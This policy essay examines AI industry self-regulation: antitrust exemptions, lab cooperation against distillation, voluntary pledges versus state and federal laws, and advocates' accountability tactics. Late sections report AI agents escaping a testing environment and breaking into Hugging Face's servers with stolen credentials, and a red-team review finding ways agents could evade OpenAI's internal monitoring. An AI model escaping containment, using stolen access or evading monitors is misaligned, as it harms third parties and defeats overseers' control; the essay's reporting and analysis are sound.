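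Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill. But the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

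The suspicion is reasonable, although a slowdown might not protect the leaders from every competitor, because developers outside the agreement could catch up if only the leading labs held back. The leaders might still profit, because each could spend less on competing while charging its subscribers the same price. The exemption would protect them much more if it also let them set conditions for companies that had not joined.

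Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the competition agencies instead. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

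Guidance would not stop private plaintiffs like the four consumers from suing. The guidelines that the agencies withdrew in December 2024 would have done little for the leading labs anyway. They offered safety zones to groups with no more than 20% of a market, or to research ventures with at least three independent competitors. A few small developers could have met those conditions more easily than an alliance of the leaders.

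Congress has already partly protected joint research and organisations that develop standards. Under a 1993 law, courts must judge their work by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss rather than triple it. The protection for joint ventures does not cover agreements to restrict the supply of products. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for safety pauses agreed through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Those conditions would also partly address the complaint that outsiders are excluded, because outsiders could see why the companies had paused and challenge a pause that was no longer needed.

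### Rivals who copy

Distillation means using one model's answers as training data for another. A company can use it to make a small, cheap version of its own large model, but a competitor can also use it to copy abilities that were expensive to develop. In Senate testimony in April 2026, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, described the most detailed public report of such copying. In it, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

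That same month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American labs were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, so the scale of the sharing is unclear, but the report is consistent with what the Forum has published. The Forum had issued a brief on distillation in February, and in June Meserole told Congress that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would fail unless someone also dealt with distillation.

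The safety argument is serious. In *Adversarial Distillation*, the Forum explains that a copier can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. A lab might spend months training its model to refuse to help with cyberattacks, and a rival could then copy the model's coding skill without the refusals. If the rival publishes the weights, anyone can use them. Meserole added that hostile governments could use the copied abilities against the United States.

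The commercial argument for sharing information about those who copy models is just as strong. A lab that spends heavily on a model does not want a competitor to sell a similar one for much less. Sharing protects that investment but disadvantages companies outside the Forum, including some that could probably meet its definition of a frontier developer. An entrenchment theorist would expect this pattern.

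The Forum's definitions make it hard to separate the two motives. The Forum counts distillation as authorised if it happens within a company or under a permissive licence, and says that adversarial distillation often breaks the developer's terms of use. But whether distillation is authorised doesn't determine whether the resulting model is safe. A start-up might copy a model without permission, add strong safeguards and sell a harmless tutoring program, while a Forum member might weaken the safeguards when distilling its own model. Only the start-up would be breaking another company's terms, although the member's model could be more dangerous.

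People who copy nothing also face a risk. The Forum acknowledges that the methods it describes all have benign uses, which makes detection difficult. A researcher who sends a model thousands of hard questions to test its reasoning may look much like someone collecting training data. If one lab flags the account and warns the others, the researcher could lose access to several leading models at once, and the Forum has published no way to appeal.

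Labs would have good reason to cooperate against distillation even if they cared only about revenue, so their cooperation is little evidence of whether the Forum can make them put safety first. We would learn more from knowing whether they share warnings about copiers who threaten safety but not sales, or pass warnings to the open-weight developers who might be copied next. Bloomberg's sources described cooperation against Chinese competitors.

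## Do voluntary promises delay binding law or prepare it?

The pledges carry no penalties, so their most important effect may be on whether legislators pass laws that do. A legislator who hears that AI companies already test their models may decide that a law is unnecessary, or that the companies could easily comply with one. Critics worry about pre-emption by self-regulation, in which companies adopt voluntary rules to make stricter law less likely. American lawyers also use "pre-emption" to mean a federal law overriding state law, which several leading labs have wanted too. If Congress overrode the states' AI rules without passing any of its own, the voluntary promises would be the only AI rules left.

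### How a promise can head off a law

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) assume that campaigning for a law takes time and money, so consumers do it only if they expect the law to benefit them enough to justify the effort. Companies can prevent a campaign by voluntarily reducing pollution first, which leaves less for a law to achieve. They need to reduce it only enough that campaigning is no longer worthwhile.

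Suppose a strict pollution law would be worth 50 to the public but cost 20 to win, for a net gain of 30. If companies voluntarily make improvements worth 31, the law would add only 19, so nobody will spend 20 to win it. The public gains 31 instead of 30, and the companies avoid the stricter law. This is roughly why Maxwell and colleagues found that, under certain conditions, self-regulation can leave some people better off and nobody worse off, once one counts the costs of influencing policy. To stop the campaign, the companies have to offer at least what the campaigners could have won after expenses.

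They tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They could not observe the threat of regulation directly, so they used growth in conservation group membership as a stand-in. When the threat grew, companies cut their releases. The result shows that companies respond to political pressure, but not that their cuts prevented any particular law.

The favorable conclusion about welfare may not apply to AI. American factories have had to report their toxic releases to the government since the late 1980s, so campaigners could check whether the cuts were real. Outsiders could find public evidence for only about half of what AI companies promised the White House. If campaigners overestimate what a pledge delivers, a company can end their campaign with improvements worth much less than 31. The public is also divided. A promise to test for biological weapons might satisfy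 some safety advocates but give nothing to people worried about discrimination, who would then have fewer allies in a campaign for a law.

Modest promises do seem to weaken demand for binding law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments that presented voters, activists and government officials with companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. AI pledges have rarely had such complete participation. The White House commitments of July 2023 came fairly close among the leading American developers of the time, but Google and Meta both stayed out of the Paris Call.

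### Why a signature reveals so little

Suppose a law would cost an AI company 100 and has a 50% chance of passing, so the company's expected cost is 50. The company can also sign a pledge that costs 10 to carry out.

Because of the pledge, legislators might decide that a law is unnecessary, which would cut its chance of passing to 20%. The company would then pay 10 for the pledge and an expected 20 for the law, a total of 30.

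Legislators might instead see the same pledge as evidence that the rules are workable, which would raise the chance of a law to 70%. But by then the company would have hired the staff and built the tests, so the law would cost it only 30. Its expected cost would be 10 for the pledge plus 21 for the law, or 31 in total.

The company signs, and saves almost the same amount, whether binding law becomes much less likely or much more likely. Observers can therefore infer from its signature that it expects to benefit, but not which of these will happen.

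A company's later lobbying is more informative. If a law would cost the company 100 because it hasn't prepared, each ten-point drop in the chance of passage reduces its expected cost by 10. Once it has prepared and the law would cost it only 30, the same drop saves it 3. It then has less reason to fight the bill, and it might even welcome one that would cost an unprepared rival the full 100. So if pledges prepare the way for law, companies should become less hostile to bills that require what they already do.

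### SB 1047 and the federal alternative

California's Senate Bill 1047 was an early test of this question in 2024. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo annual third-party audits and keep the ability to shut the models down promptly. Both houses of the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

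OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued in an August 2024 letter that the federal government, not individual states, should deal with the risks of frontier models. Anthropic asked for extensive changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

On 29 August, as the bill was clearing the legislature, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to new models before release. Sam Altman welcomed OpenAI's agreement and said it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. He did not name the bill, but OpenAI had just asked California to leave the subject to the federal government. Anthropic had told Newsom a week earlier that the bill was probably worth having. The two companies made the same voluntary promise while taking opposite positions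 on the law, like the two cases in the invented example.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored SB 1047, used the companies' promises as an argument for it. He replied to OpenAI that the bill only required large labs to test their models for catastrophic risks, as they had already committed to do. This was a good argument for the testing requirement, but it did not cover the annual audits, which the companies had never promised.

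Newsom gave other reasons in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings, and he warned that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve. Companies had offered federal cooperation as an alternative to state law, but nothing in the message suggests that this offer decided the outcome.

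In August 2025, five months after proposing its voluntary partnership with the federal government, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Congress had set no binding standard for frontier models, so under the second option a voluntary agreement would have replaced a state law. This is the best evidence that a leading lab hoped to substitute promises for legislation, because OpenAI proposed the substitution in writing.

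Other efforts would have stopped state laws altogether. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to do the same. Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed the ban. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, but *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating similar language by November. In December, President Trump signed an executive order on a national policy framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places the order within a wider effort to remove regulation that the administration considers a burden on innovation. According to Moses, the targets of a Justice Department task force include California's laws.

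Many in the industry wanted federal law to override state laws so that they would not have to follow a complicated patchwork of rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Following fifty sets of rules would be expensive, even for a company that kept all its promises. That expense is a reason to adopt one federal standard, but the 2025 ban did not include one.

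### From promise to duty

Wiener tried again in 2025 with a bill much closer to what the companies already did. After SB 1047's defeat, Newsom had convened a group of experts who recommended "trust, but verify". Wiener followed their advice in July by turning SB 53 into a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it in September. Large developers must now follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law.

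California's SB 53 is the clearest case of a voluntary promise preparing a binding law. Companies had already written safety frameworks and promised them at Seoul, and SB 53 made them mandatory in California from January 2026. Legislators did not have to invent the document or guess whether a company could produce one.

The new law also leaves out much of SB 1047, including requirements that companies be able to shut down their models and undergo outside audits. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the law became weaker and lost provisions on safety and liability after lobbying by the technology industry. The leading labs had already said they would do most of what it still required, but the addition of penalties was important.

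The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A lab that promises to stop training if its safeguards fail can clearly break that promise, so it takes more legal risk than a lab that promises only to consider appropriate measures. The law lets companies rewrite their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and explain the change. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause a month after SB 53 took effect, mainly because of competition. No public evidence links its decision to the law, but any lab's lawyers could see that vague wording carries less legal risk.

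New York followed a similar path. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois has since passed a similar law, and all three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

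The companies became less hostile, as the example predicts. Anthropic had given SB 1047 only lukewarm support but endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI and Meta did not back SB 53 in advance but spoke well of it after Newsom signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic also welcomed the RAISE Act at its signing but kept asking for a federal law. However, the bills had become easier to accept, so it is unclear from the companies' reactions how much the earlier pledges had changed their minds. People close to a company may also oppose a law that the company accepts. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the main funders of Leading the Future, a campaign group that set out to defeat Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, when he ran for Congress.

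In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation as an alternative to law for general-purpose AI models. Developers would follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties. The proposal failed, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 included binding duties for such models. A voluntary code of practice followed in July 2025 to explain how companies could meet those duties.

The code turns several familiar promises into detailed instructions. Developers of the most capable models write a safety framework, define levels of risk, decide in advance which levels are acceptable and give the framework to the EU's AI Office. They must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The code goes further than SB 53, though companies still propose their own risk levels. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the safety and security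 chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act in some other way or risk fines of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

### Congress catches up

The copying reached Congress in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to third-party audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) described this as making the leading state laws into nationwide standards. In less than three years, an idea that began as company policy had been adopted in an international pledge, then a state law, then a draft federal bill.

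The draft did not copy state law exactly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft did not require actual harm before an event counted as a critical safety incident. Companies would therefore have had to report some events earlier than under state law. But the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, which many safety advocates would especially want to hear about.

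In return, the draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This was better for the public than the 2025 ban because it would have replaced state rules with federal ones, though it might still have stopped a state from going further. After seven weeks of feedback, Obernolte and Trahan published a new version, the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower override of state law, according to their announcement on Capitol Releases.

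The July version divided developers into tiers by computing power and spending. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists a published safety framework, registration and an annual independent audit among the duties of "large" developers, those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. But the audit would have checked only whether such a company followed its chosen framework, so a company with a weak framework could have passed. Only "very large" developers would have had to show that their safety practices were adequate, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. The bill went well beyond industry practice in one respect, by allowing the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

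The labs had changed their positions too. In March 2025, OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership. By June 2026, its blueprint for a federal law proposed mandatory evaluations, though the evaluators could not have blocked a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the blueprint's most important requirements, including its evaluations and audits, relied on methods that did not exist yet. A company could support such a law without taking on much immediate burden.

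By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that none of the three main proposals in December would override stronger state laws, and that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

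| Proposal | What it builds on | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Outside evaluation, which companies have promised in various forms | A federal power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Outside evaluation and the Trump administration's current handling of new models | Official approval before an advanced model's release |
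| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Government evaluators inside companies, government-set standards, liability for a model's unintended actions and possible limits on the growth of capabilities |
| California's recommendations | SB 53 and the state's new audit laws | State-set standards, compulsory outside testing at every stage, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors |

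FRONTIER stays closest to what the companies already do or have promised. MONITOR would take the decision to release a model away from them, although Altman and Microsoft had both asked for licensing in 2023. Schiff also borrowed from the industry. In September he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions and that a law should require them at every company (Schiff, 2026).

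The SAFE AI Act is the furthest from what the leading labs would have chosen. Its regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve or how much computing power and other resources go into them, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. No leading lab has accepted an outside authority with that power. In the same week, though, Altman and Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of AI and suggested that labs agree on their own limits. Legislators could cite this proposal in support of the bill, but lobbyists could also use it to argue for waiting.

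The bill's sponsors don't regard promises as a substitute for law. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments, and she treats that record of self-regulation as a reason to legislate.

Newsom has come to share this view. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), he compared leaving regulation to the companies to allowing "the fox to guard the henhouse". The November recommendations include outside audits and a way to shut models down, both of which were in the bill he vetoed in 2024. They go further than that bill because the state could order the shutdown itself. Moses thinks AI labs tend to oppose any such power, so their response to it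 will be a better test than their response to another transparency rule.

The delay was substantial, whatever caused it. SB 1047's audits would have begun in January 2026. A California bill that Newsom's successor signed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators voted to speed it up. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until 18 months after it became law.

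Meanwhile, California has created a voluntary scheme by statute. SB 813 sets up state-approved auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. A company that does can use the audit in court if someone sues it over harm from its AI, although the audit would not settle the case. FRONTIER and MONITOR would also rely on independent verification organisations. If companies use the Californian auditors, Congress will find it easier to make audits compulsory because the auditors will already exist, but the companies will also be able to argue that compulsion is unnecessary.

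### The law that might have passed

Nobody can know whether a stronger law would have passed without the pledges. Congress has often failed to regulate technology companies, and Schiff counts social media among its failures. A strict federal law on frontier models was probably unlikely in 2023 whatever the companies promised. It is more plausible that the pledges helped stop SB 1047, which needed only Newsom's signature. But they might have made no difference to his decision, or they might have mattered more than he admitted in his veto message.

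It is just as hard to credit the pledges with the bills of 2026, because legislators who had the pledges to copy were also reacting to frightening events. Trahan has written that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model moved her to support the June draft, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Newsom's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from testing environments. Without the pledges, the same events might have led to a slower and clumsier law, because nobody would have tried out safety frameworks or incident reports. Or they might have led to a stricter one, because legislators would have had no moderate version to start from.

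The companies' lobbying in 2027 should make it clearer whether the pledges delay binding law or prepare for it. Any of the three federal bills that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. By then, the companies that signed Trump's accord should have hired outside auditors. The companies could tell Congress that these auditors make a law unnecessary, or ask it to require every developer to hire them.

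## What can safety advocates do with these bodies and pledges?

Advocates can embarrass a company for breaking a promise that no court would enforce. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called this accountability politics in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), their book on international campaign networks. Once a government publicly commits to a principle, campaigners can publicise any gap between its words and its conduct. One of their examples is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which the Soviet Union accepted provisions on human rights. Dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to document violations, and supporters abroad quoted the accords back at Soviet officials. The authorities still imprisoned many of the group's members, but they now had to explain why they were violating an agreement they had signed.

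The tactic also works on insincere promises, because critics can quote a pledge even if the company signed it only for publicity. Safety advocates who expect little to change at first may therefore still want companies to sign.

### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's late safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave campaigners an unusually clear case. On 2 April 2025, eight days after the release, the company told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and would publish a report, but a week later it had published nothing. A six-page summary appeared in mid-April, a more detailed version on 28 April and a longer report in late June. Some of this delay was due to Google's policy of publishing one detailed technical report for each family of models, and only after making the family generally available (*Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, 2025). People could therefore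 use a preview for months before the full report came out.

On 29 August, 63 British parliamentarians from more than ten parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. They signed PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the company's chief executive. PauseAI campaigns for governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, and its volunteers had emailed their own representatives to ask them to sign.

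The parliamentarians relied partly on a narrow promise Google had made at Seoul, to disclose "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part in its testing. This obliged Google only to be open about whether a government had tested its models, not to allow such testing. But when journalists asked whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model, Google would not confirm that it had.

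The letter demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and disclose who outside the company tested each model and when.

In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), Google said that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the institute and other outsiders test its models. But the campaign also got Google to give TIME an answer it had withheld from journalists in the spring. The institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release, and the other outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

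Google handled its next flagship model differently. The Stack's coverage of the Gemini 3 launch that November could already link to a detailed safety report. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) summarizes outside testers' findings, such as a "moderate" potential for misuse in radiological and nuclear matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained that Google had not named these testers, so nobody could ask them to confirm its summary. In December, when it announced a closer partnership with the British institute, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3.

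Google therefore moved in the direction the parliamentarians wanted without admitting any fault. It is hard to know how much the letter contributed. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply that same August, and Google had signed the accompanying code of practice. From January 2026, California's SB 53 required developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deployed it. Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October 2026, with separate sections on independent testing for several kinds of risk. By then it had legal as well as reputational reasons to publish.

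The demand about deployment may need rewriting because the parliamentarians' definition depends on public access. It would not cover a model that only chosen customers can use, even if the company restricted it because it was dangerous. Google at first released Gemini 4 Argon only to selected users, on 30 September, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety two weeks later. OpenAI avoided reporting in a different way in 2025, when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model.

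Other companies were no better. Nolan notes that Meta's document on Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first. But British politicians had more influence over Google DeepMind because its headquarters are in London, and a company with a reputation for caution has more to lose from criticism. Public shaming may therefore put the most pressure on companies that already behave better than their rivals.

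### When a broken promise is also illegal

A company that breaks a public pledge can face a penalty under consumer law as well as embarrassment. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for deception if the company makes a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

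In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled and accepted an order about its privacy practices. The FTC later accused it of breaking that order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. No general federal privacy law had required Facebook to make the original promises, but the FTC could enforce them once Facebook had made them.

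The FTC has used the same power over claims about AI. In 2024 it brought a case against Evolv, which sold AI-based security scanners to schools, for exaggerating how well they detected weapons. Evolv settled, agreed to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

Neither case involved a pledge on frontier AI, and such a pledge would be harder to use. Companies made the White House and Seoul commitments to governments, so the FTC would have to show that the commitments also influenced customers. That would be easier if a company had cited the pledge in its advertising. Vague wording is another obstacle. Investigators can check a company's claim that it tests every model before release, but a promise to "work toward" sharing information is much harder to call false. A company that sincerely meant to keep a pledge and later changed its mind may not have deceived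 anyone. Consumers cannot sue under the federal act themselves, so advocates would have to persuade the FTC to bring a case or rely on state consumer laws.

SB 53 is better suited to the purpose. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Nobody has to show that a customer relied on the statement. But only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, so campaigners still need that office to act.

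### Arguments inside the companies

Employees can use a public promise in arguments that outsiders never hear, which makes their successes hard to document. One failure did become public. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 people familiar with the team told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. Both of the team's leaders had just left, and OpenAI broke it up. Although OpenAI had promised a specific share, only insiders could see whether the team was getting it.

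Outside evaluators may have more success, particularly after an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

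METR then published a second review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, in October. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor the AI agents working inside the company for misbehaviour. They found several ways an agent could escape notice. They also found that when they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained by practising tasks and receiving rewards for success. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published the same month, OpenAI reported that it now monitors all such runs, and all evaluations, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

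This is the strongest evidence that advocates' access can change what a lab does from day to day. OpenAI reports that it now monitors part of its work that it previously didn't, which goes well beyond issuing a new policy document. No outside campaign could have demanded the change, because nobody outside knew about the gap. But the Hugging Face break-in had already given OpenAI a good reason to improve its monitoring, so METR may only have sped up a change the company would have made anyway. Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI's account of the new monitoring until an evaluator checks it.

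The Frontier Model Forum can be useful in a similar way by paying for evidence that no single company controls. It helped fund and coordinate a randomised trial in which Panoplia Laboratories, an outside group, tested whether novices did better at laboratory work relevant to a biological threat with language models than with only the internet. Google considered early results from the trial when it assessed Gemini 3, although the trial had used an older Gemini model. Google concluded that Gemini 3 had not reached the company's threshold for dangerous biological capability, so the trial informed the decision to release the model but did not prevent the release.

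### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026, about three weeks before METR's second review came out. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI announced that an investigation had found the fired safety team members "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The company told Forlini of a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations or link them to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

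Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking to the press and believed they had stayed within the mandates of their jobs. They wrote that the company had never handled an investigation like this before and was still developing its policies as the work went on. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

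In Wang's case, by contrast, OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She answered that the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI may have found real breaches of its rules, and the researchers may have followed what they took to be normal practice, but outsiders can't tell without the details. Either way, the dismissals could deter other staff from talking to evaluators, who rely on those conversations to learn where to look. An employee who doesn't know which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or some people inside the company, but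 that list doesn't include outside evaluators.

Korbak and colleagues also used accountability politics. They reminded OpenAI that Sam Altman had publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and asked the company not to use the dismissals as an excuse to back out. They quoted its chief scientist's warning that people were losing the ability to follow models' reasoning. Their worst fear about METR has not come true. OpenAI continued to work with METR and on 16 November named it as one of four organisations that would place assessors inside the company.

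### A pledge shrinks

Altman had made his promise in response to a similar one from Anthropic, so competition between labs can sometimes raise standards as well as lower them. Advocates then tried to define what the promise meant. That same month, a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, set out conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

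OpenAI responded to the demand for access with its own terms. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle is that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce that has protocols for agreeing the scope of the work, resolving disputes, talking to employees and publishing results.

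NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought this fell far short of Altman's promise, and described the access as much more restrictive than an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and its choice of partners, especially as nobody had forced OpenAI to start it. But he noticed that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling September's White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Advocates can respond by quoting the stronger promise, as Mowshowitz did, though so far this has not won the assessors wider access.

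### The price of access

Evaluators who work with a lab lend it some of their credibility. OpenAI could announce four respected partners before any of them had published a finding from the new programme, and a customer or legislator might take their involvement as proof that its models were safe. The evaluators can object if the company overstates what they checked, but a correction rarely gets as much attention as the announcement.

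Safety advocates also have to accept some secrecy. Delaying publication makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but it is much harder to justify for evidence that a company broke its own policy, since publishing that evidence wouldn't help attackers. If the same waiting period applies to both, the company may be able to launch a model before customers learn that it skipped a test.

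Companies can also withdraw access whenever they want. No American law gives METR a right to examine OpenAI's monitoring, so METR has to consider whether OpenAI will invite it back after a harsh report. That may lead evaluators to soften their conclusions without anyone asking them to. METR's October review suggests that this is not inevitable, because it included findings awkward for OpenAI, and the company kept working with METR afterwards.

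The community's small size adds to the problem. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which now assesses the company. Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic. People who know one another can share technical details quickly and with more trust, but they may find it harder to criticise a former colleague or a future employer. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help with conflicts created by job moves but won't do much about those created by friendships.

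Working with these bodies may lead advocates to drop some of their demands. This drawback is the hardest to measure, because organisations seldom announce that they have given up on a goal. An evaluator who agrees to examine a lab's monitoring has a reason to talk about better monitoring, and less reason to ask whether the lab should be training the model at all. Fligstein and McAdam would expect incumbents to welcome challengers on these terms, because the labs get useful criticism and still decide whether to train the model.

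### The case for staying outside

Some advocates have concluded that taking part is not worth it. In October 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had founded in 2016 and then opened to civil society. Access Now had not seen the partnership change its corporate members' attitudes or get them to consult civil society regularly. The two also disagreed about facial recognition, because Access Now wanted to ban uses of it that enable mass surveillance. The partnership was much more open than the Frontier Model Forum, which has never offered membership to campaign groups. If membership of the partnership brought little influence, advocates have reason to doubt that an occasional invitation to a workshop will bring more.

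PauseAI has a more basic reason to keep its distance. It wants governments to halt the labs' research, and helping a lab test its next model would imply that building the model was acceptable. PauseAI's goal also makes it hard for a company to offer it a partnership.

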